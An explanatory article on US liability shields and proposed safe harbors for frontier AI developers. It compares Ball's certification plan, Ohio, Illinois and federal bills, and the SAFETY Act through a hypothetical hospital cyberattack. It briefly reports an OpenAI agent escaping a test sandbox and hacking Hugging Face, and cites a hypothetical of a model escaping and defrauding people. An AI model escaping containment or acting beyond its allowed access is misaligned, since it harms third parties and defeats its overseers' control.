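# What federal liability shields teach about safe harbors for frontier AI

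## What is a liability shield, and what would it protect an AI developer from?

A liability shield is a law that bars, caps or hinders lawsuits over harm that a product or service causes. Some shields cover an industry unconditionally. A safe harbor is a shield that a company gets only if it passes a review or meets conditions listed in the statute. Congress has passed shields of both kinds, covering nuclear plants (1957), medical devices (1976), vaccines (1986), small aircraft (1994), online services that host copyrighted material (1998) and anti-terrorism products (2002). Several proposals would extend safe harbors to the developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models.

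The value of such a law to a developer depends on the liability the developer would face without it. In a hypothetical case, a developer sends a frontier model to an outside evaluator, and the model passes in March. In April the developer ships an update that weakens one of the safeguards against misuse, and nobody notices. In June a user employs the model in a cyberattack on a group of hospitals, which costs them $1 billion. The hospitals bought nothing from the developer and never agreed to its terms of use. The attacker has too little money to be worth suing.

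### What the hospitals would have to prove

The hospitals have no contract with the developer, so they would sue in tort, the body of law that lets people recover money from whoever wrongfully injured them. Their most obvious claim is negligence. They would have to show that the developer owed them a duty of care, that it fell below the standard of care (the level of caution the law expects), and that this lapse caused their loss. They can bring this claim without a contract. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that a company must take reasonable care not to harm the person or property of anyone it foreseeably puts at risk.

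Lawyers often describe the standard of care with a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, in *United States v. Carroll Towing*. Let B be the cost of a precaution, P the probability of the accident it would prevent, and L the size of the loss. Skipping the precaution is negligent if B < P × L. Suppose that repeating the March evaluation after the April update would have cost $2 million and reduced the chance of an attack causing $1 billion in losses by one percentage point. The expected saving is 0.01 × $1 billion, or $10 million, which is five times the cost of the test, so a developer that skipped it would have been negligent.

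Juries rarely see such clear numbers, so they hear experts and look at what other firms do. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts treat a breach of industry safety standards as strong evidence of negligence. But courts typically regard obeying regulations as necessary to avoid liability, not sufficient. A safe harbor changes this by making compliance with its conditions sufficient.

Under strict liability, the injured party does not have to prove carelessness. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work?* gives the example of a neighbor's dog that slips through a fence and damages a car. The neighbor pays for the damage no matter how good the fence was. Courts apply strict liability to a short list of abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area, and they rarely add to it.

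They also apply it, in part, to defective products. Product liability law recognizes three kinds of defect:

- A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own design, such as one bottle in a million with a cracked neck.
- A design defect is a danger built into every unit. Many states ask the plaintiff to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger; some ask whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect.
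- A warning defect is a failure to tell users about a foreseeable danger.

Liability for manufacturing defects is fully strict. Design and warning claims usually depend on what was reasonable, which makes them close to negligence claims. The April update looks like a design defect because it reached every user of the model at once. A warning claim would do little for the hospitals because only the attacker was in a position to read a warning.

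Even with good proof of carelessness, the hospitals' claims could fail because of the type of harm they suffered. Ramakrishnan points out in a 2026 law review article, *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, that negligence law imposes a duty to avoid purely economic loss only in narrow circumstances. Wiped servers may count as property damage, and injured patients would have strong claims of their own. But the hospitals might recover nothing for revenue they lost while their computers were locked rather than wiped.

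A hospital suing an AI developer over a criminal's attack faces another difficulty, because courts tend not to hold a defendant responsible for a third party's misuse that it could not have foreseen. AI companies have publicly acknowledged that serious misuse is possible, which van der Merwe and colleagues think will make it hard for the companies to call an attack unforeseeable. But some courts have protected gun makers even from suits over foreseeable misuse, and states could split over AI in the same way. Even if the hospital wins, it can collect only what the developer and its insurers are able to pay.

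### How courts have treated AI claims so far

Ramakrishnan concludes that ordinary negligence is the only tort that clearly applies to AI developers today. No state court has clearly settled whether software is a product, which would make strict liability possible, or a service, which would not. The best-known ruling is in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit against a chatbot maker by the mother of a 14-year-old user who had killed himself. In May 2025, a federal trial court in Florida refused to dismiss her design defect claim. Lawyers disagree about how much that decided. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) reports that the court rejected the blanket argument that software falls outside product law, while Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes the product question as still open. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so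 no appeals court will decide the question in that case.

Plaintiffs may be able to win without a court classifying the software as a product. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing features that addicted young users. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* expects the verdict to influence thousands of similar suits. In February 2026 a San Francisco court agreed to coordinate twelve suits against OpenAI. According to the National Law Review, the plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thinking, and that OpenAI rushed it to market without adequate safety testing. KQED reported on December 1, 2026 that the families were still waiting to learn whether the law can hold the company responsible.

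Those plaintiffs used the chatbot or lost a relative who did. The hospitals did not use the model and were harmed by someone else's crime, so lawsuits over two mass shootings are a closer comparison. OpenAI has asked a Florida federal court to dismiss three suits over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. It argues that it is not liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. A victim's widow told the court that OpenAI cannot hide behind the First Amendment, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. British Columbia has sued OpenAI in California over a February 2026 school shooting in the province. Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting* reports its central allegation, that company leaders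 rejected an internal recommendation to alert the police to the shooter's chats. If the province can prove that, OpenAI will have difficulty arguing that the violence was unforeseeable.

Sometimes an AI system causes harm without a human attacker. In July 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped from an isolated test environment and hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face. A public interest law group sued OpenAI in September, arguing that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents," as quoted in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026). Product liability fits such a case badly because, according to Ramakrishnan, it does not cover harm from models that a company runs internally and has not sold. A California statute bars defendants from arguing that the AI acted on its own. The law is less clear elsewhere, and *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks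 as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic, a rival developer, has called liability for autonomous AI an open legal question.

California's attorney general filed a different type of suit in November. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that the state calls the company a public nuisance and wants a judge to order changes to its practices and make it give up related profits. OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major lab has identified. Eight other states had filed coordinated complaints against OpenAI in October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, compare the grounds for those complaints to earlier claims against Meta. A shield that covered only private suits for damages would leave all nine states free to continue.

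### State law and federal law

Tort law is mostly state law, developed largely by judges, so the hospitals' rights depend on which state's law applies. Federal courts hear many of these disputes, usually because the parties come from different states, but they apply state tort law. The *Garcia* ruling was a federal judge's interpretation of Florida law, so it does not bind Florida's courts.

Congress can override all of this because, under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, valid federal law displaces conflicting state law. Lawyers call this preemption. A statute may preempt state law expressly, or a court may infer preemption, for instance where a company could not obey both the state rule and the federal one. Many federal safety laws, however, contain a savings clause, which preserves state lawsuits.

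A safe harbor enacted by one state would only partially protect a developer that sells nationwide, because it would change only that state's tort law. If California enacted one, a hospital in Ohio could still ask an Ohio court to apply Ohio law to an attack on computers in Ohio, and courts often apply the law of the place where the injury happened.

### The forms a shield can take

Full immunity is the strongest form of liability shield. The court dismisses the suit however careless the defendant was, unless a narrow exception applies. The Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness Act of 2005 gives this protection to makers of vaccines and drugs for declared health emergencies, except in cases of willful misconduct.

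Preemption can be just as final, but only within the scope of the federal law. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that federal premarket approval of a medical device bars state claims that would impose requirements different from, or additional to, the federal regulator's. Patients can still sue under state law when a manufacturer violates the federal requirements.

A damages cap leaves the right to sue intact and limits the sum. Congress chose this for nuclear accidents.

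An affirmative defense defeats a claim if the defendant proves that it met the statute's conditions. Online services use one when copyright owners sue them over users' uploads. The defendant may have to go through discovery, in which each side hands over relevant documents, before it can win.

The weakest form is normally a rebuttable presumption, a conclusion that the court must start from but the other side can overturn with evidence. Texas, for example, presumes that a manufacturer is not liable for a design that met mandatory federal safety standards, but the plaintiff can rebut this by showing that the standards were inadequate. In a negligence case the plaintiff has to prove carelessness anyway, so a bare presumption that the developer took reasonable care adds little. A presumption becomes powerful when the statute requires unusually strong evidence to overturn it or allows only a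 few grounds for doing so, such as fraud. Such a presumption can protect a company better than an affirmative defense with demanding conditions, so ranking shields by name is only a rough guide to their strength.

The table shows how each form would affect the hospitals, assuming that without a shield they would win their full $1 billion, that the developer could pay it, and that the cap is $200 million.

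| Form of shield | What the hospitals recover | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1 billion | Proof of negligence or a defect |
| Full immunity | Nothing | The statute alone, unless an exception applies |
| Preemption | Nothing or $1 billion | Whether approval of the March model covers the April version, and whether the update broke a federal requirement |
| Damages cap | $200 million | The figure in the statute |
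| Affirmative defense | Nothing or $1 billion | Whether the developer proves that it met every condition, including any on updates |
| Rebuttable presumption | Nothing or $1 billion | Whether evidence about the April update overturns the presumption |

No-fault compensation can accompany any of these. It pays injured people from a fund without requiring proof that anyone was careless. If Congress paired full immunity with a $300 million fund for such attacks, the hospitals would recover up to 30% of their losses instead of nothing, and probably sooner than through a lawsuit.

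### How a company earns protection, and why lawmakers offer it

Some shields, such as those for medical devices and anti-terrorism products, cover a product that a reviewer has examined. Others depend on how a company behaves. An online service, for example, keeps its protection from copyright claims by removing infringing material when the copyright owner complains and by cutting off repeat offenders. In the hospital case, a product shield would lead the parties to argue about whether the model the attacker used in June was still the one that passed review in March, while a conduct shield would shift the argument to whether the developer tested its updates and watched for misuse, as the conditions required. A statute can combine the two by approving a product on condition that its maker keeps monitoring it.

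Lawmakers usually give one of two reasons for granting protection. One is to keep a useful product on the market. In the 1980s, two of the three US makers of the diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis vaccine withdrew amid a wave of lawsuits, and Congress responded with the vaccine shield. Nothing similar has happened in frontier AI. Ramakrishnan observes that a handful of companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on the next generation of systems. Ramakrishnan does worry that strict liability would discourage developers from releasing useful capabilities, because they would pay for the harms while much of the benefit went to others. But courts applying a negligence standard can already take those wider benefits into account. The case for a shield to keep products available therefore becomes stronger only if courts move toward strict liability or insurers stop covering developers.

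The other reason for a safe harbor is to reward caution. A developer that tests thoroughly today gains evidence that could help it at trial, and a safe harbor would turn that into protection it can count on. Federal officials have treated the idea as unproven. NTIA's *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024), part of a Commerce Department report on AI accountability, noted that few commenters addressed safe harbors. Some of them doubted that AI companies should have one, while a number favored protecting researchers who test AI systems.

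Van der Merwe and colleagues accept that a legislature may let compliance with regulation block lawsuits, but they urge caution. Official requirements can fall behind a fast-moving technology, and companies may influence the regulator that writes them. Ordinary liability gives a developer a reason to do more than the rules require. If passing the March test had been enough to secure immunity, the developer in the hospital case would have had much less reason to spend $2 million on a second test in April.

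## Which AI safe harbors have been proposed, and what does each ask in return?

Proposed AI safe harbors differ widely in what they require of developers and which harms they cover. The most demanding proposal requires a yearly audit by a private inspector licensed by the government, while the least demanding requires the company to publish documents about its model and keep them current. One bill protects developers only after a catastrophe, and another only when a doctor, lawyer or other licensed professional was using the product.

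### Private certification

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) presents the most fully worked-out design. A government commission would license private bodies to write safety and security standards for AI developers. Developers could choose whether to sign up with one of these bodies, which would audit them once a year if they did. A developer that passed would get a safe harbor from all tort claims over harm that other people cause by misusing its models.

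The protection disappears if the developer was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. It covers only tort law, so suits under civil rights or consumer protection statutes would continue. It also doesn't cover what a developer does with its own models. Ball, writing the year before the Hugging Face hack, gives the example of an OpenAI model that escapes from a test and starts defrauding strangers, and thinks OpenAI should probably be liable.

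In the hospital case, certification would probably defeat the suit because skipping the April test was ordinary negligence. Gross negligence is a far more serious lapse, and failing to notice an update's effect is a poor example of it.

A developer can lose its protection if the certifier withdraws it for breaking the rules or if the commission revokes the certifier's license. Revocation ends protection for every developer the certifier has certified, including those that did nothing wrong. This is meant to stop companies from all choosing the most lenient certifier, because each would then depend on the good behavior of the rest. Ball calls revocation a blunt instrument and expects the commission to use it only after serious misconduct.

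The shield is limited to misuse because Ball sees AI as a platform technology, like electricity or the telephone, and victims of telephone fraud cannot sue the phone company. Intelligence also plays a part in everything people do, so almost any misuse of AI is foreseeable, and the usual legal test of foreseeability would put no clear limit on what a developer might owe. But the comparison with telephones has a weakness. Ball's own list of desirable safeguards includes monitoring model use to catch illicit requests, and a developer that does this can turn away a would-be attacker in the middle of the job, which a phone company can rarely do.

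Ball also offers weaker versions. A legislature could limit the safe harbor to smaller incidents, such as those causing less than $500 million in property damage. For larger incidents, such as the hospitals' $1 billion loss, the developer would get a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care or no protection. A legislature could instead use the presumption for every claim, though some developers might then decide that certification isn't worth the trouble.

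California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, is similar. The state would designate private certifiers, and developers they certify would gain an advantage in lawsuits over personal injury and property damage.

### Ohio's strong presumption

A bill in the Ohio General Assembly, *H. B. No. 628*, would also reward voluntary certification. The state attorney general would license independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that check AI products against a plan the attorney general has approved. Each license would specify which risks the IVO may verify. The program would be open to makers of any AI model or application and to companies that deploy one.

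A verified company would get a rebuttable presumption against liability for personal injury and property damage. The presumption would apply only if a licensed IVO had verified the product at the time of the injury and the injury arose from a risk the IVO had checked. If the IVO had checked the model only for help with biological weapons, the presumption would not apply when the hospitals sued over a cyberattack.

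Where the presumption does apply, it is hard to overturn. The injured person must prove one of six kinds of misconduct, and must prove that it caused the injury. The evidence has to be clear and convincing, a higher standard than the more-likely-than-not test in most civil suits. The six kinds are:

- intentional, willful or reckless misconduct
- misleading the IVO to obtain verification
- failing to keep to what the company told the IVO
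- failing to meet a condition of the verification
- failing to disclose new risks, known weaknesses in safeguards or material changes in the product's risks
- failing to carry out fixes that the IVO ordered

The list does not include ordinary carelessness, so a hospital in Ohio that proved the developer negligent under Learned Hand's formula would still lose unless it also proved one of the six items on it. Its best argument would be that the April update materially changed the model's risks and the developer did not disclose the change. The developer would answer that it could not disclose a change it had not noticed. The Ohio bill's wording allows both readings, because it refers to "known shortcomings" of safeguards but does not apply the word "known" to material changes.

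### Immunity for catastrophes in Illinois

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, Senate Bill 3444, would make a developer immune from liability for "critical harms" that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, if it met two publication duties. No inspector would be involved. Before releasing a model, the developer must publish and follow a safety and security protocol that summarizes at a high level how it tests for critical harms, what results would worry it and what safeguards it uses. At release, it must publish a report that summarizes the test results and its response to any risks it found.

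Neither document needs approval. The developer must disclose in the protocol whether it will use outside testers, but it does not have to use any. It may also redact trade secrets and other proprietary information.

A critical harm is the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The model must have caused or materially enabled the harm either through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or by acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. The Illinois protection begins only when losses are large, whereas Ball suggests weakening protection once losses pass a certain size. A developer whose carelessness contributed to 99 deaths or serious injuries would face ordinary negligence claims, but could be immune if the number reached 100.

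The hospitals would probably keep their right to sue, because a human attacker used the model and cyber weapons are not on the list. If an AI agent had instead broken into the hospitals by itself, the developer could claim immunity, provided that the full $1 billion counted as property damage.

The Illinois bill also waives both publication duties if the developer does not reasonably foresee a material difference between the new model and one it has already evaluated. A developer with a similar protocol complies automatically if it agrees to be bound by the safety requirements in the European Union's code of practice for AI. It can also comply by signing an agreement that lets a federal agency test its models. The protection does not depend on what the agency finds, although releasing a model after an alarming result might count as recklessness.

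Under the last shortcut, a developer can qualify for immunity by complying with another state's "substantially similar" framework. California already requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, so a developer might gain immunity in Illinois without doing anything new, and Illinois would have given up its residents' right to sue for nothing in return.

### The RISE Act's protection for professional tools

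The *RISE Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill sponsored by Wyoming Republican Cynthia Lummis, covers mistakes made by AI products that licensed professionals use in serving clients. If a doctor harmed a patient by relying on an AI product's false answer about a drug interaction, the developer could be immune from the patient's suit. To qualify, the developer must publish a model card and a model specification before release, keep both current, and give professionals clear documentation of known failures. The model card describes the product's training data, test results, intended uses and limits. The model specification contains the instructions that shape the product's behavior, including any hidden from users.

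The bill protects only developers, so the patient could still sue the doctor. The reason given in its findings is that professionals already have a duty to understand the tools they use, and they need information from the developer to do so. The bill therefore allows less secrecy than the Illinois one. A developer may redact a trade secret from the specification only if the secret has nothing to do with safety, and must justify each redaction in writing.

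Immunity does not cover recklessness, willful misconduct or fraud. After releasing a new version or discovering a serious new failure, the developer has 30 days to update its documents. If it misses the deadline, it loses immunity for any later harm that the missing update causes. So a developer that finds a dangerous flaw could stay silent for 30 days and keep its immunity, unless a court decided that its silence was reckless.

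The RISE Act would not protect the developer in the hospital case, because the attacker was not a professional serving a client. But within its narrow scope, it would have a broader effect than any state bill, because it would override state law nationwide.

### Mandatory review without a shield

Ohio would offer developers protection in exchange for verification, while the leading federal proposal would require verification without offering protection. The federal proposal began as part of the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released in June 2026. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), the draft would require large developers to publish and follow safety plans, report incidents and submit to outside audits, or face civil penalties.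 Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that it would also block some state AI laws for three years. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the 269-page draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

In July, Obernolte introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, a narrower U.S. House bill drawn from the draft (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). It has five original cosponsors, including Trahan (Ripon Advance, 2026, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*).

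The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire a federally licensed independent verification organization (IVO). These are companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over the previous three years. At least every six months, the IVO would report on whether the developer's safeguards are good enough that its models' expected benefits outweigh their catastrophic risks. Each violation could cost the developer up to $1 million a day.

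A good report would not directly affect the developer's liability, because the July text gives developers no immunity, damages cap, affirmative defense or presumption. It does give IVOs broad immunity. If a catastrophic risk materializes in a model that a licensed IVO assessed, the victims cannot sue the IVO under state or federal law. The only exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by willful misconduct, which the victims must prove by clear and convincing evidence. The bill takes its definition of willful misconduct from the 2005 law that protects makers of emergency vaccines and drugs. If a disaster destroyed property but injured nobody, the owners could not sue the IVO even if it had deliberately falsified its report.

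IVO reports could still influence a trial against the developer, because the bill doesn't prevent either side from using them as evidence. The developer would have to publish redacted copies. It could offer a favorable report as a sign of reasonable care, and the hospitals could point to a warning that the developer ignored. The jury would decide how much weight to give each report.

The bill would also preempt state requirements that impose new obligations on AI developers for catastrophic risk disclosures, outside auditing or incident reporting. In *Riegel*, the medical device case, the Supreme Court treated the duties behind tort suits as state requirements, so a developer might argue that a jury cannot find it negligent for failing to commission an outside audit. That argument looks weak because the FRONTIER Act preserves generally applicable laws that do not target AI developers, and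 ordinary negligence law fits that description.

California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws that impose safety requirements on AI developers without offering a liability shield in return. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires published safety frameworks, whistleblower protections and incident reports within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027 and will require incident reports within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). In July 2026 Illinois enacted SB 315, the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits start in 2028, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) explains. Legislatures can evidently obtain disclosure and even audits without granting immunity.

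Much of what these laws require falls within areas the federal bill would take over. The bill refers to "new" obligations, which would invite a dispute over whether it covers existing laws. Ohio's program would have a better chance of surviving because it is voluntary and imposes no obligations. The immunity in Illinois's SB 3444 would probably end, because that bill stops applying once the federal government adopts overlapping requirements for frontier developers.

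House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached a floor vote by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that does not pass before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

| Proposal | What the developer must do | Protection | Harms covered | Main exceptions | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
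| Ball | Pass a yearly private audit | Full safe harbor from tort claims | Misuse by others | Gross negligence, recklessness, deceit | Policy paper |
| Ohio HB 628 | Obtain and keep IVO verification | Presumption that is hard to rebut | Injury and property damage from verified risks | Six kinds of misconduct | Lapses at the end of the 2025–2026 session unless passed |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Publish a protocol and a report, and follow the protocol | Immunity | 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage | Intent, recklessness | Lapses in January 2027 unless passed |
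| RISE Act | Publish a model card, a specification and known failures | Immunity | Errors in professional use | Recklessness, willful misconduct, fraud, late updates | Lapses January 3, 2027 unless passed |
| FRONTIER Act | Hire an IVO (mandatory for the largest developers) | None for developers; near-total immunity for IVOs | Catastrophic risks | For IVOs, willful misconduct causing death or serious injury | Lapses January 3, 2027 unless passed |

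### Bills that would widen liability

Other members of Congress want to make it easier to sue developers. The AI LEAD Act, from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would make developers liable for defective design, failure to warn and breach of express warranty, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act*. Plaintiffs could bring claims modeled on product liability without first persuading a state court that software is a product. The bill would also void contract terms that unreasonably limit a developer's liability. That would help the developer's customers more than the hospitals, which have no contract with the developer.

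Two proposals from October 2026 respond more directly to AI agents that cause harm. Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy introduced a bill that would make the developers and operators of agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). A week later, Trahan released a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties, such as the hospitals, to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Trahan also cosponsors the FRONTIER Act, so she evidently sees verification as an addition to lawsuits rather than a substitute for them. On the day Trahan released her draft, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a separate framework for catastrophic AI risks (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

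### Who wants a shield, and who opposes one

OpenAI backed the Illinois immunity bill. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent is the most prominent opponent of a shield. On September 15, 2026, he told the House Financial Services Committee that the government should not give AI labs "a blank check on liability" (Bracken, 2026, *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*). He called liability the best guarantee of safety and urged both houses of Congress not to consider a waiver. He repeated the point on CNBC the following week. Pringle (2026), in *If AI is going to destroy humanity*, quotes him objecting that people in the industry warn of a 10% chance of extinction while the labs ask to be relieved of liability. He added that the labs could slow down whenever they wanted.

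Bessent's account of what the labs want is too broad. He was speaking days after Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on AI companies to slow down. In the passage Bracken quotes from his plan, Amodei asks for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations." That sounds like relief from antitrust law, which restricts coordination between competitors. Ball points out that developers who share safety information directly with one another risk breaking that law. Such a waiver would not affect the hospitals' claims. Bessent's objection applies much better to the bill OpenAI supported in Illinois.

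Ball and Bessent disagree more deeply about whether courts can set sensible standards for AI. Ball fears that judges and juries with no expertise would set the first standards, and that a single bad ruling could delay American AI development by months while China catches up. Bessent, by contrast, wants developers to worry about what a court might do to them.

His position appears to be the administration's as well. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) describes the administration as embracing legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House prefers lawsuits to new rules, but that experts doubt existing law covers agents that act on their own. If the experts are right, withholding a shield will not be enough to make developers pay for that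 kind of harm. Congress would have to create the liability first, as the Hawley–Murphy bill tries to do.

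## How does the SAFETY Act exchange government review for legal protection?

The SAFETY Act is the federal shield closest to the hospital case, because it protects companies that victims might sue after somebody else's attack. Its name stands for Support Anti-terrorism by Fostering Effective Technologies, and Congress passed it in November 2002 in the same law that created the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). A company that sells bomb detectors to airports, for example, can ask DHS to review its detector. If DHS approves it and a terrorist later gets a bomb past it, the injured can collect only a limited sum from the company, and possibly nothing.

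The statute appears in the United States Code as *Support Anti-Terrorism by Fostering Effective Technologies* (2023), and DHS's final rule, *Regulations Implementing the Support Anti-terrorism by Fostering Effective Technologies Act of 2002* (2006), sets out how the program works. DHS argued in the rule that the September 11 attacks had disrupted the market for terrorism insurance, and that a single insurer might be unable to spread the risk of a huge attack widely enough. It also believed that fear of lawsuits was slowing the development of useful technology, but it did not name any product the public had lost as a result. Congress, by contrast, had seen two vaccine makers leave the market before it passed the vaccine shield.

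### What DHS considers

The statute lists seven criteria:

- whether the US government has already used the technology, or it has otherwise proved useful and effective
- whether it is ready for immediate use
- whether the seller faces extraordinarily large or unquantifiable liability to third parties
- whether the seller would probably keep it off the market without protection
- how much risk the public would face without it
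- what all feasible scientific studies indicate about its ability to reduce harm
- whether it would be effective in defending against terrorism

The list covers both whether the technology works and whether the public would have to do without it if there were no shield. The AI safe harbors proposed so far omit the second criterion, so a developer could qualify under Ball's plan, or the Ohio or Illinois bill, for a model it would have released anyway.

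DHS has almost complete freedom in applying the criteria. The 2006 rule added two more: the judgments of other government officials and any factor that DHS considers relevant. DHS can weigh all the criteria as it likes and approve a technology that fails some of them.

"Technology" covers equipment, software and services, including consulting. It does not have to be new, but someone must have designed, modified or bought it for the specific purpose of stopping terrorism or limiting the damage. A general-purpose frontier model would probably fail that test, though a service that scans chat logs for people planning attacks might pass.

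### A short and private review

The applicant describes its product, supplies evidence that it works and gives details of its insurance. DHS has 30 days to decide whether the application is complete, then 90 days to approve it, reject it or ask for more information. It can take another 45 days without giving a reason. A rejected applicant cannot appeal.

DHS reviewers may consult outside experts, meet with the applicant or carry out their own studies, but the rule does not require them to. They can rely on test results from the applicant or a laboratory it hired. They can also consider whether a product is substantially equivalent to one DHS approved earlier. The applicant must certify under penalty of perjury that the facts it submits are accurate and complete to the best of its knowledge.

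Applying is cheap. DHS's *Supporting Statement for SAFETY Act*, a paperwork estimate, assumes that an application for basic protection takes 80 hours at $100 an hour, or $8,000, and that the higher level of protection takes another 40 hours. These figures cover the forms and probably leave out the cost of the tests behind them. On the program's home page, *SAFETY Act*, DHS reports that a growing number of applications lack the information reviewers need to judge whether the technology works.

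DHS treats the whole application as confidential, including the fact that a company applied, and it keeps its rejection notices confidential too. Reviewers sign nondisclosure agreements, and DHS screens them for conflicts of interest. This secrecy helps keep bombers from learning a bomb detector's blind spots. It also protects trade secrets, a concern for half of the 16 parties that commented on the earlier version of the rule. But outsiders can't check how closely DHS examined a product or find out how often it rejects one. The FRONTIER Act would take a middle course by making AI developers publish redacted copies of their verification reports.

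### Designation and the insurance cap

DHS offers two main levels of protection. The basic one, called designation, caps what the seller can owe for an attack at the amount of liability insurance that DHS requires it to carry. If DHS requires $50 million of coverage for the bomb detector, and the seller would otherwise owe victims $1 billion, the victims share $50 million, or 5% of what they would have been owed.

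To set the required amount of insurance, DHS looks at the seller's existing policies, the coverage comparable sellers carry and data on past mass-casualty losses, among other things. Under the statute, DHS cannot require more insurance than private insurers reasonably offer on the world market, or coverage so expensive that it would unreasonably distort the price of the product. It can let a seller insure itself but cannot force it to. The cap therefore depends heavily on what insurers are willing to sell. If insurers cut back coverage for a risk because it has become more dangerous, the most DHS can require falls as the possible losses rise.

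If the seller lets its insurance lapse, its liability stays capped at the same amount, but victims would depend on the seller having enough money to pay. DHS can end the designation of a seller that fails to certify its coverage, but under the 2006 rule, sellers must confirm their coverage each year only if DHS asks.

Designation also changes the lawsuit. Victims must sue in federal court, although the court generally applies the law of the state where the attack happened. They cannot win punitive damages. They can recover for pain and suffering only if they suffered physical harm, and the seller pays only its own share of those damages. The court also subtracts any compensation that victims are entitled to from other sources, such as their own insurance. A business with $30 million in losses and a $20 million insurance payout could claim only $10 million from the seller, even before the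 cap applied.

### Certification and the government contractor defense

Certification is the higher level and comes on top of designation. It gives the seller a rebuttable presumption that it qualifies for the government contractor defense, which can defeat a claim completely.

The Supreme Court established that defense in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). David Boyle, a Marine helicopter copilot, survived a crash off the Virginia coast but drowned because he could not get out. His father sued the manufacturer, arguing that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outward, against the pressure of the water. The Court held, five to four, that federal interests can displace state law in such a case. If the military chose the design, a suit against the manufacturer would in effect challenge a policy decision for which nobody could sue the government. Contractors would also raise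 prices to cover the risk, so taxpayers would end up paying the damages.

The Court allowed the defense only if the government had approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment had conformed to them, and the contractor had warned the government about any dangers that it knew of and the government did not. Without the duty to warn, a contractor would have had a reason to keep quiet about risks.

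The SAFETY Act keeps the name of this defense but replaces most of its conditions.

| | *Boyle* | SAFETY Act certification |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | The federal government | Anyone, including private companies |
| Specifications | The government approves them | The seller writes them |
| Test for the product | It conformed to the approved specifications | DHS finds that it will work as intended, conforms to the seller's specifications and is safe for its intended use |
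| Known dangers | The contractor must have warned the government | The seller must give DHS its safety and hazard analyses |
| Burden of proof | The contractor must prove the three conditions | The victim must prove that the seller deceived DHS |

These changes remove much of the original justification. When a private stadium buys certified vehicle barriers, no government official chose the design, and taxpayers are unlikely to bear the cost of a judgment. The argument for protecting the seller then rests mostly on the quality of the DHS review.

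The statute requires a "comprehensive review of the design" before certification. It does not define "comprehensive," and neither the statute nor the rule requires DHS to test the product. DHS's *Certifications*, the official list of certified products, adds that a technology must have "demonstrated confidence of continued effectiveness." That sounds demanding, but the deadline is the same 90 days, and DHS can review the designation and certification applications together.

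A victim can overcome the presumption only by showing that the seller acted fraudulently or with willful misconduct when it submitted information to DHS. The 2006 rule made this harder by requiring clear and convincing evidence and proof of a deliberate intent to deceive, neither of which appears in the United States Code. Because of the confidentiality rules, the victim may also need a court order to see the documents that would prove the deception. The presumption survives if the seller's application was careless but honest, or if the seller did something wrong only after the review ended. Ohio's AI bill would give victims more options because it lists six grounds for overturning its presumption, including a failure to disclose new risks.

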